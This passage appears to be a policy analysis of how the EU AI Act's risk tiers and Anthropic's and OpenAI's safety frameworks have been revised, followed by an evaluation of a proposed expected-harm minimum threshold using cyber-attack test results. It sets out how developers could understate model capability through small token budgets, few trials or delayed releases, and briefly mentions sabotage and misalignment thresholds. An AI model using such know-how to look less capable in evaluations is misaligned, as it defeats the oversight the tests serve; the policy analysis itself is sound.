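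AI Office officials can compare the test samples in signatories' unredacted reports with the companies' conclusions. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the Commission did this for even a few models a year, without telling companies in advance which tests it would run, every provider would have a reason to report its results accurately.

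## How tiers and thresholds are changed

The European Commission can change some of the AI Act's categories itself, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Other changes need a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their thresholds at any time without a public body's approval.

| What changes | Who decides | Which public body can block it | Latest change |
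|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Commission | Parliament or Council | None yet |
| EU compute threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council | None yet |
| Banned practices and starting dates | Parliament and Council | Either of the two | July 2026 |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Anthropic | None | 2026 |
| OpenAI's thresholds | OpenAI | None | April 2025 |

### What the Commission can change by itself

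Under Article 7, the Commission can add, reword or delete uses in Annex III by *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under powers granted by a law. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. To delete a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission cannot add a ninth area under Article 7, and changing the bans in Article 5 requires legislation.

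The amended Act, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. A change can therefore take effect without Parliament voting to approve it, as long as neither institution objects.

The European Commission has not yet changed Annex III. It must consider every year whether the annex and the bans need amending, and it published its first review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. For that review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission consulted national governments, read 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents. About a fifth of the respondents suggested additions to Annex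 III. The Commission proposed none, mainly because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and nobody had experience of using them.

The European Commission's handling of chatbots that offer emotional support is an example of this caution. One government and several other respondents worried about chatbots that act as therapists but are not sold as medical devices. The Commission accepted that most of them fit none of the uses in Annex III, but decided to watch how the existing bans and disclosure duties worked before adding anything. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a listing would impose heavy duties on every provider, but the newest incidents in the review were already almost a year old when it was published.

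The Commission may now be unable to add a use to Annex III until 2 December 2027, however strong the evidence. Article 7 belongs to the part of the Act that legislators postponed in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives that date as the article's new starting date for Annex III.

The Commission's power to change the compute threshold depends on a different test. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives two examples, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Article 51(3) does not rank these reasons or require the Commission to show that the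 models it would release from the duties are safe, as Article 7 does for uses.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the European Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities in an internal note from February. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's official text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP at the end of July. In California, state officials can recommend a new figure, but only the legislature can adopt it.

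### How the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties

Businesses had been asking for a delay since at least July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

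In the recitals published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators explain that they delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. They say this would have made starting on time far more expensive for companies than expected. They do not claim that tools for ranking job applicants or scoring credit had become less dangerous.

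The standards were late. Providers that follow official standards are legally presumed to comply, so without standards each provider has to work out for itself what, for example, "sufficiently representative" data means. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

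Public bodies and standards committees caused at least part of this delay. The Commission's guidelines on classification were months late, and member states were slow to appoint authorities. As a result, a job applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 will have fewer protections.

Critics made a similar point while the proposal was still under negotiation. In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but warned that postponing the high-risk duties could weaken protection of fundamental rights. More than 120 civil society groups had opposed the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025. But Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks, which use AI to score credit, were glad of the extra time.

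The European Commission originally proposed a movable date. According to a footnote in its review, the duties for Annex III would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they take the decision about timing away from the Commission. However, the duties can't start early even if the standards are ready in the spring of 2027.

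Parliament and the Council failed to agree on the Digital Omnibus on AI in April but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start. If a firm first sells a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies to private employers for years without meeting those duties, provided it does not significantly change the design. Under the old date, only tools on sale before August 2026 would have qualified. Many providers will lose the exemption when they rebuild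 their product around a newer model, but the exemption gives providers a reason to keep an old design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What Anthropic dropped and added

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often than the EU revised the AI Act, and sometimes just before a rule took effect. Version 2.2, which came into force on 14 May 2025, changed one footnote about the level 3 security standard, according to Anthropic's changelog. That standard sets out whom the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this group, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

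The change may have been a sensible correction, since few companies could stop a skilled employee with legitimate access. But Anthropic discovered or admitted this only when the standard was about to apply to it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The biggest change concerned pausing. Anthropic had called earlier versions a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. GovAI compared the two versions and found that the new one no longer implies this.

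Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for more than one level of capability ahead. It had promised to achieve protection against theft by state hackers by itself, but now only recommended it for the whole industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed for assessment without setting a threshold. Anthropic gave no reason for these removals. GovAI suggests that the company may have decided these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

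Two weeks after deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level AI researcher threshold, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The change also ended the duty to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment, before Anthropic had declared that any model had crossed the old threshold.

Anthropic lowered some standards but kept its existing safeguards, including those for chemical and biological weapons, and added a threshold for sabotage. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models where they pose significantly more risk than public ones. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it went ahead. According to GovAI, no other developer was then doing this in a structured way. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument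 that a model adds little to the risk competitors already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

The other addition was a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. By 2 April, Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching these projects is progress, but it is much easier than stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

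Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May. Most of the changes were small, but version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. It publishes a marked-up copy of most revisions, so outsiders can check what changed, but only after the change has taken effect.

### The argument about acting alone

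Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If one careful company stops and the rest continue, the less careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic adds that it had expected to persuade governments and rivals to act too, by showing them the evidence when a model crossed a threshold. But the evidence was ambiguous. Quick biology tests could not settle how high the risk was. A long laboratory study did not settle it either, partly because stronger models were available before such studies ended. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

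Some of the planned safeguards may also be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

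These are good reasons to doubt that one company can make the whole industry safe, but weaker reasons for that company to release a model it considers unacceptably dangerous. The argument depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge this because it earns its revenue there. The argument also leaves out what a pause could achieve. GovAI notes that a pause would be a credible signal that the company thought the risks were serious, and might push governments to act. Reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying a release would not have the same effect.

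GovAI first reacted badly to the new policy, mostly over the pause commitment, but became more positive as it studied the policy. It reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use an exception to get out of it, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option because it considered an honest statement better than a commitment nobody would keep. It still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

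GovAI also points out that when crossing a threshold could mean a pause, Anthropic had a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The new policy reduces this incentive, and a company may be franker about risk if it doesn't have to stop. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether someone outside the company acts on what it reveals.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of letting people believe it had bound itself to pause. One reply is that the promise always had an exception. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI concludes that the commitments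 were conditional in principle, but says Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

The exception is only a partial defence, because it was in a footnote and Anthropic did not invoke it. Invoking it would have meant pointing to a competitor's conduct and, under the policy, working hard to persuade the US government to regulate. Anthropic avoided both by rewriting the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. GovAI reports that others think the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

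A fairer description is that Anthropic withdrew a promise before it had to keep it. It did so openly and gave its reasons, and no evidence has emerged that it secretly released a model the old policy would have stopped. But people who relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it, had no say in the change and have less reason to rely on the next promise.

Under its previous policy, Anthropic planned for strong safeguards but could weaken them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it plans for more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It will also try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. If every company adopted this policy, each could wait for another to strengthen its safeguards first.

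### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI had already allowed for competition in its revised Preparedness Framework, published ten months earlier. The revision also removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had no practical role in its work, and kept High and Critical. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Under the EU's Code of Practice, published three months after the revision, OpenAI had to address persuasion again in a different document.

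When OpenAI removed the Medium level, it also changed the condition for release. A model previously had to score medium or below with safeguards in place, whereas the new test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither test is precise, but the old one at least required OpenAI to grade the model with its safeguards, and outsiders could compare that grade with a written description.

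The revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

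The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards accomplish little once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI mostly inconveniences people defending their systems by blocking the same help. The clause's conditions are also stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, particularly the requirement that OpenAI keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival.

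But several companies can reason this way in turn. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak filters. A second relaxes its own filters slightly, because the extra risk is small compared with what the first has already caused. A third then does the same, citing the second. Each step may pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the risk, while attackers have more models to choose from and a better chance of finding one with a flaw. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge a rival's safeguards, which it usually knows much less about than its own.

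### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic paused even after it had dropped its promise to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

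The delay counts against the harshest reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic had abandoned pausing for good. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide whether the improvements are good enough to end it. The policy did not require the delay, so Anthropic would not break it by starting again in January with the work half done.

The delay also illustrates the collective action problem. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay at one company would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth as long. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, and it does not measure the benefit of better security at Anthropic. Still, it supports Anthropic's claim that a company acting alone can do little to slow the field.

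Companies that agree to slow down together might break competition law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei had asked for an exemption in September so that developers could coordinate on safety. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators.

### What a public vote adds

Competition helped to change both kinds of rule. Anthropic openly cited its rivals, and OpenAI's framework explicitly accounts for them. The pressure was less direct in the EU, where companies complained about costs and legislators accepted that these had become too high. Legislators also had a stronger reason than competition, because the standards were late, so lobbying alone does not explain the Omnibus.

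The timing was also similar. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties days before they would have started, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before first applying it. This may be innocent, since people often learn that a rule is impractical only when they have to follow it. But that is also when following it starts to cost money, and an outsider can't easily tell whether impracticality or cost led to the change.

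The vote in the EU gave opponents eight months to argue, and the text changed in that time, though the original dates were not kept. The Commission had wanted to abolish the registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk tier. The data protection authorities objected, and the law published in the Official Journal keeps registration with a shorter form. Legislators also used the law to add the bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Anthropic's critics, by contrast, could respond to version 3.0 only after it had taken effect.

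Slow public procedures protect good rules from hasty weakening, but they also delay needed tightening and keep outdated rules in place. OpenAI put stricter security rules on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, and no legislature could have acted that fast. The EU has kept the same compute threshold since 2024, despite requests from member states to update it.

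## A common minimum threshold calculated from expected harm

Developers' cyber thresholds are hard to compare because OpenAI's depend on a model's skill and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm the model adds. Expected harm could put them on one scale. It is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success, so it is measured in deaths or dollars for any kind of attack.

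### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend setting capability thresholds based on an acceptable level of risk, then relying mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. Setting them this way requires a *risk model*, which describes the ways an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. For instance, if a regulator has limited how much an AI system may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, a risk model helps estimate how capable a system would have to be to exceed that limit.

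The method has a precedent in the US nuclear industry, where regulators use risk limits to help decide which safety measures power plants need.

A shared unit would expose inconsistencies, such as a company's cyber threshold allowing ten times as many expected deaths as its biological one. As with the criteria in the EU's Code of Practice, managers could not easily move a limit set in advance, but they could skew the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

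Choosing the limit is a moral judgement, and limits differ across other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### The formula and its baseline

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this approach with actual numbers. They wanted a minimum threshold, or "floor", that every company would share and outsiders could check. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. One of the researchers works at CeSIA, a non-profit that later co-signed the open letter calling for stricter enforcement of the AI Act.

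For each type of attack, they calculate the harm that AI adds:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm per success. The values marked 1 are for a world with the AI model, and those marked 0 are for a world without AI. Adding up the results for all types of attack gives the total for a model that anyone can use online. A multiplier then adjusts for how widely the company releases it:

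harm under a given form of release = *s* × harm under public access

The multiplier *s* is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. The paper sets it at 2 for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because users can then remove its safeguards and run as many copies as they can afford.

With a baseline that excludes AI, a company can't excuse a reckless release by pointing to its competitors' models. But the formula can then count the same harm more than once. If three companies release equally capable models, it attributes the full harm to each, although many criminals would need only one of them. The formula is therefore better suited to judging whether an ability is dangerous than to dividing blame among companies.

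### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add to these costs if anyone could use it.

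Take ransomware and network takeovers at large companies. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at $4 million each, which makes $100 billion. It then assumes that AI brings 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra ones succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The table gives the whole calculation, with the four rarest types of attack combined.

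| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and takeovers, large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
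| Data theft and extortion, large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Rarer attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The calculation counts only extra attempts, so it assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If the gangs already attacking large firms also raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the ransomware row for those firms would come to $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

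The total is too high in one respect, because it leaves out AI's help to defenders. Email providers can use AI to catch phishing, and software makers can use it to fix flaws. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if better defence cancelled all the added harm in the first four rows.

The row for rarer attacks already looks out of date. It assumes that only 1% of the extra attempts to use zero-days to break into well-protected organisations would succeed. GPT-6 Astra has since built a working attack on a widely used browser. If those extra attempts succeeded 20% of the time, the rate the paper assumes for today's attackers, they alone would add $1.25 billion a year.

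### How far access would have to fall

The paper compares the total with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Getting down to it would take a multiplier of:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

Safeguards would therefore have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Effective exposure is calculated by multiplying the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work, and how much of their activity the company fails to detect, then adding how much leaks out by other routes.

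Suppose a company's vetting lets in 5% of would-be attackers, who can then use the model's full capabilities. Usage limits halve their pace, and monitoring misses 40% of what they do. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. If leaks add half a percentage point, the total is 1.5%, which just meets the target, and leaks account for a third of it.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of added harm a year, and that open weights would raise it to $135.8 billion. Limiting access to vetted customers would leave about $0.3 billion. On these figures, a scheme such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue could be safe enough, but a public chatbot with good filters could not.

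But the authors guessed these multipliers. For vetted access, they assume that safeguards would remove 99.9% of the harm from low-skilled criminals but only 91% of the harm from state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. An auditor would have to replace the guesses with measurements, such as how often vetting accepts a false identity and how often jailbreaks work. The multipliers are the most useful part of the calculation, because measuring them would make "trusted access" a standard that a company could fail to meet.

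### What the billion-dollar comparison can support

California's figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. In the paper's table, only the two most extreme types of attack cause more than $1 billion of harm per successful attack on average, and together they contribute about $10 million a year to the total. The authors therefore say the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview would cross California's threshold, and they use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

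The target for exposure also depends on the baseline. It rises from 1.5% to about 7% if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, and falls to about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. The finding that public access would add more than $1 billion is more robust. With the central baseline, the guesses about extra attempts would have to be nearly 70 times too high to overturn it.

More seriously, the calculation hardly distinguishes Mythos Preview from much weaker models. The paper estimates that a model unable to complete a single simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, nearly all of it through phishing, fraud and common malware. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to models that people have used for years. Strictly following Koessler and colleagues and deriving a capability threshold from that limit would have produced one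 far too low for anyone to adopt.

Anterola and colleagues instead base their lowest cyber floor on the point where models first became able to carry out a whole network attack. They say this floor would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed. That makes it easier to defend, but it also means nobody has shown how much harm the floor would permit.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The floor relies on a test called The Last Ones, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to simulate an attack on a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and then take data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

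| Model | Released | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

Models were improving steadily before this table showed it. GPT-4o averaged fewer than two steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither ever finished, and no model released before 2026 did either.

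Some published figures differ from these. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, because AISI first tested an earlier version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes much of the confusion about the model's abilities to there being two versions. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for the later version and 3 of 10, rather than 2, for GPT-5.5.

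The simulated network is an easy target. The model starts with access to it, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless use the 60% completion rate in their formula as the success rate of extra attacks on large firms. When they instead multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy.

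### Fixing the budget and the number of trials

Under the proposed floor, a company must add safeguards once its model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. Testers must use the same software each time, allow the model 100 million tokens per attempt, and announce the number of attempts beforehand.

The token budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed budget, a company could test its model with few tokens, record no completions and declare the model below the floor, even though a criminal gang could pay for longer runs. A fixed budget can still understate what a model can do, since AISI expects models to do better beyond 100 million tokens. As computing gets cheaper, that budget will also match what attackers with less and less money can afford.

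The number of attempts matters because one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't complete the attack. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, but fifty in a row only about 8% of the time. A company free to choose when to stop could stop at ten. The evidence from before 2026 is weaker for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.5 made only five attempts with the full budget, and a model with a 20% success rate would fail all five about a third of the time.

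Anterola and colleagues don't want one lucky run to trigger the floor, so they base the rule on a confidence interval, the range of true completion rates that fit the results. The floor applies if the lower end of the range is above zero. For 2 completions in 10 attempts, the range is about 3% to 56%. For 1 completion in 10, the lower end is about 0.25%. With the type of interval they chose, any completion puts the lower end above zero, so a single completion still triggers the floor, as it would without the interval.

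That outcome is reasonable, because one completion proves that the model can carry out the attack. A stricter rule would make the result depend on noise again. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, GPT-5.5 would be above the floor with 3 completions in 10 and below it with 2, and published sources give both figures.

### Which models the floor would catch

In April 2026, the common minimum threshold would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. It would have changed little for OpenAI, which had already treated the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity even though that model completed none of its ten attempts. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, but the threshold would have required safeguards.

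Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a harder case. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it significantly weaker than the leading models. It still completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the floor would have applied to it. Moonshot later released the model's weights, and anyone can now run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot vet or monitor users. For such a model, a threshold is useful only if the developer applies it before release.

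The strongest models have since become far more capable than this test requires. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports twelve runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

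Kimi K3 also reaches the minimum threshold, so the threshold can't separate Astra from far less dangerous models. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed higher thresholds for models that find new vulnerabilities by themselves and for models that break into hardened targets. They set no figures for these, so only the lowest threshold is ready for use, and it matters least for the newest models.

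### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, the paper divides an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining the organism, enhancing it, preparing it for use, spreading it, and evading detection. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each stage. If a stage can be completed by more than one route, such as ordering DNA or taking a sample from nature, the chance of completing it is higher than for any single route.

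Anterola and colleagues could not supply the numbers for this calculation. Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers can use records of real incidents to correct poor estimates of cybercrime. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no such records exist, and experts have to guess how often a hypothetical attacker would succeed.

The available tests cover only parts of the process. On a test of practical virology, the best models scored about 52% when the paper was written, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test does not cover producing or spreading a weapon. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials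 were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. Other researchers can't repeat the trials to check.

The paper therefore only describes what a biological floor should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and their uncertainty. The floor would apply if the model at least roughly doubled the chance of success in the simulation's 90th-percentile result and its help was concentrated in obtaining, preparing and spreading the organism.

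The formula does not justify that last condition. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly, 10% of obtaining the organism, 5% of preparing it and 10% of spreading it. Ignoring the other two stages, the overall chance is 1 in 4,000. A model that made the planning perfect would raise it to 1 in 2,000, as would one that doubled the chance of spreading the organism. The physical stages deserve special attention because they leave more room for improvement, but help with planning can also double the expected number of deaths.

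It was right not to publish a number, because any figure would have rested on guesses at every stage, and a company could have cited it as proof of safety. The attempt also showed that there is no test that covers the whole chain, that current models do not already pass easily, and that other researchers can repeat.

### A different floor for automated AI research

Expected harm does not work as the basis of a threshold for automated AI research, because faster research has no particular victims or attack to count. Anterola and colleagues instead looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in effect already accepted. They propose that a model crosses the minimum threshold if it speeds AI progress up to five times its usual rate for at least three months.

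The figure comes from comparing OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold is double the usual rate of progress, at which a company makes 24 months' progress in a year and gains 12 months. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the usual rate, at which a company makes 15 months' progress in three months and also gains 12. The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three. The authors chose OpenAI's version because it takes more advanced AI to trigger, which makes it the least demanding threshold that all three companies could accept.

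The index used to measure progress comes from Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the baseline rate of about 16 between two earlier Claude models. Anthropic had made roughly a year's ordinary progress in four and a half months, which is well short of the floor.

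This floor is the easiest of the three to apply, but it could miss large gains. A company that progressed at four times the usual rate for a year would gain 36 months, three times the gain implied by Anthropic's threshold, without crossing the floor. The index also can't show whether automated research caused a jump or whether the company simply bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that a sudden acceleration is worrying whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger.

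The measurement also lags, because Mythos Preview's score reflects research that people and older models did before the model existed. Any acceleration that Mythos Preview causes will appear only in its successors' scores. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, because a gain that counts as five times the usual rate after three months counts as only two and a half times after six. To prevent this, outside auditors would need to test models when they finish training rather than at release.

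## Who should set the thresholds

The shared minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose would need someone with the authority to impose it. Proposals for who should hold that authority fall into four arrangements:

- Developers set their own thresholds and publish them.
- The law requires developers to have thresholds, but developers write them.
- A public body sets a minimum, and developers may be stricter.
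- A public body must approve each model.

### Developers set thresholds and publish them

Developers have the advantage in knowledge and speed. They can be the first to test the capabilities that the Frontier Model Forum wants thresholds to rely on, using unfinished models and versions without safeguards. They can also act on the results quickly, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra within a day.

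A company's own employees decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and if they say it has, the company may have to delay a product. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they added that outsiders can't tell whether companies are keeping their own commitments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

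That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both restricted their best hacking models, somewhat to their own disadvantage. However, thresholds matter most for a company that is less careful or under more pressure, and a voluntary arrangement doesn't require such a company to match its stricter rivals.

Few people still defend a purely voluntary arrangement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. Anthropic wants third parties to judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

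### The law requires thresholds and developers write them

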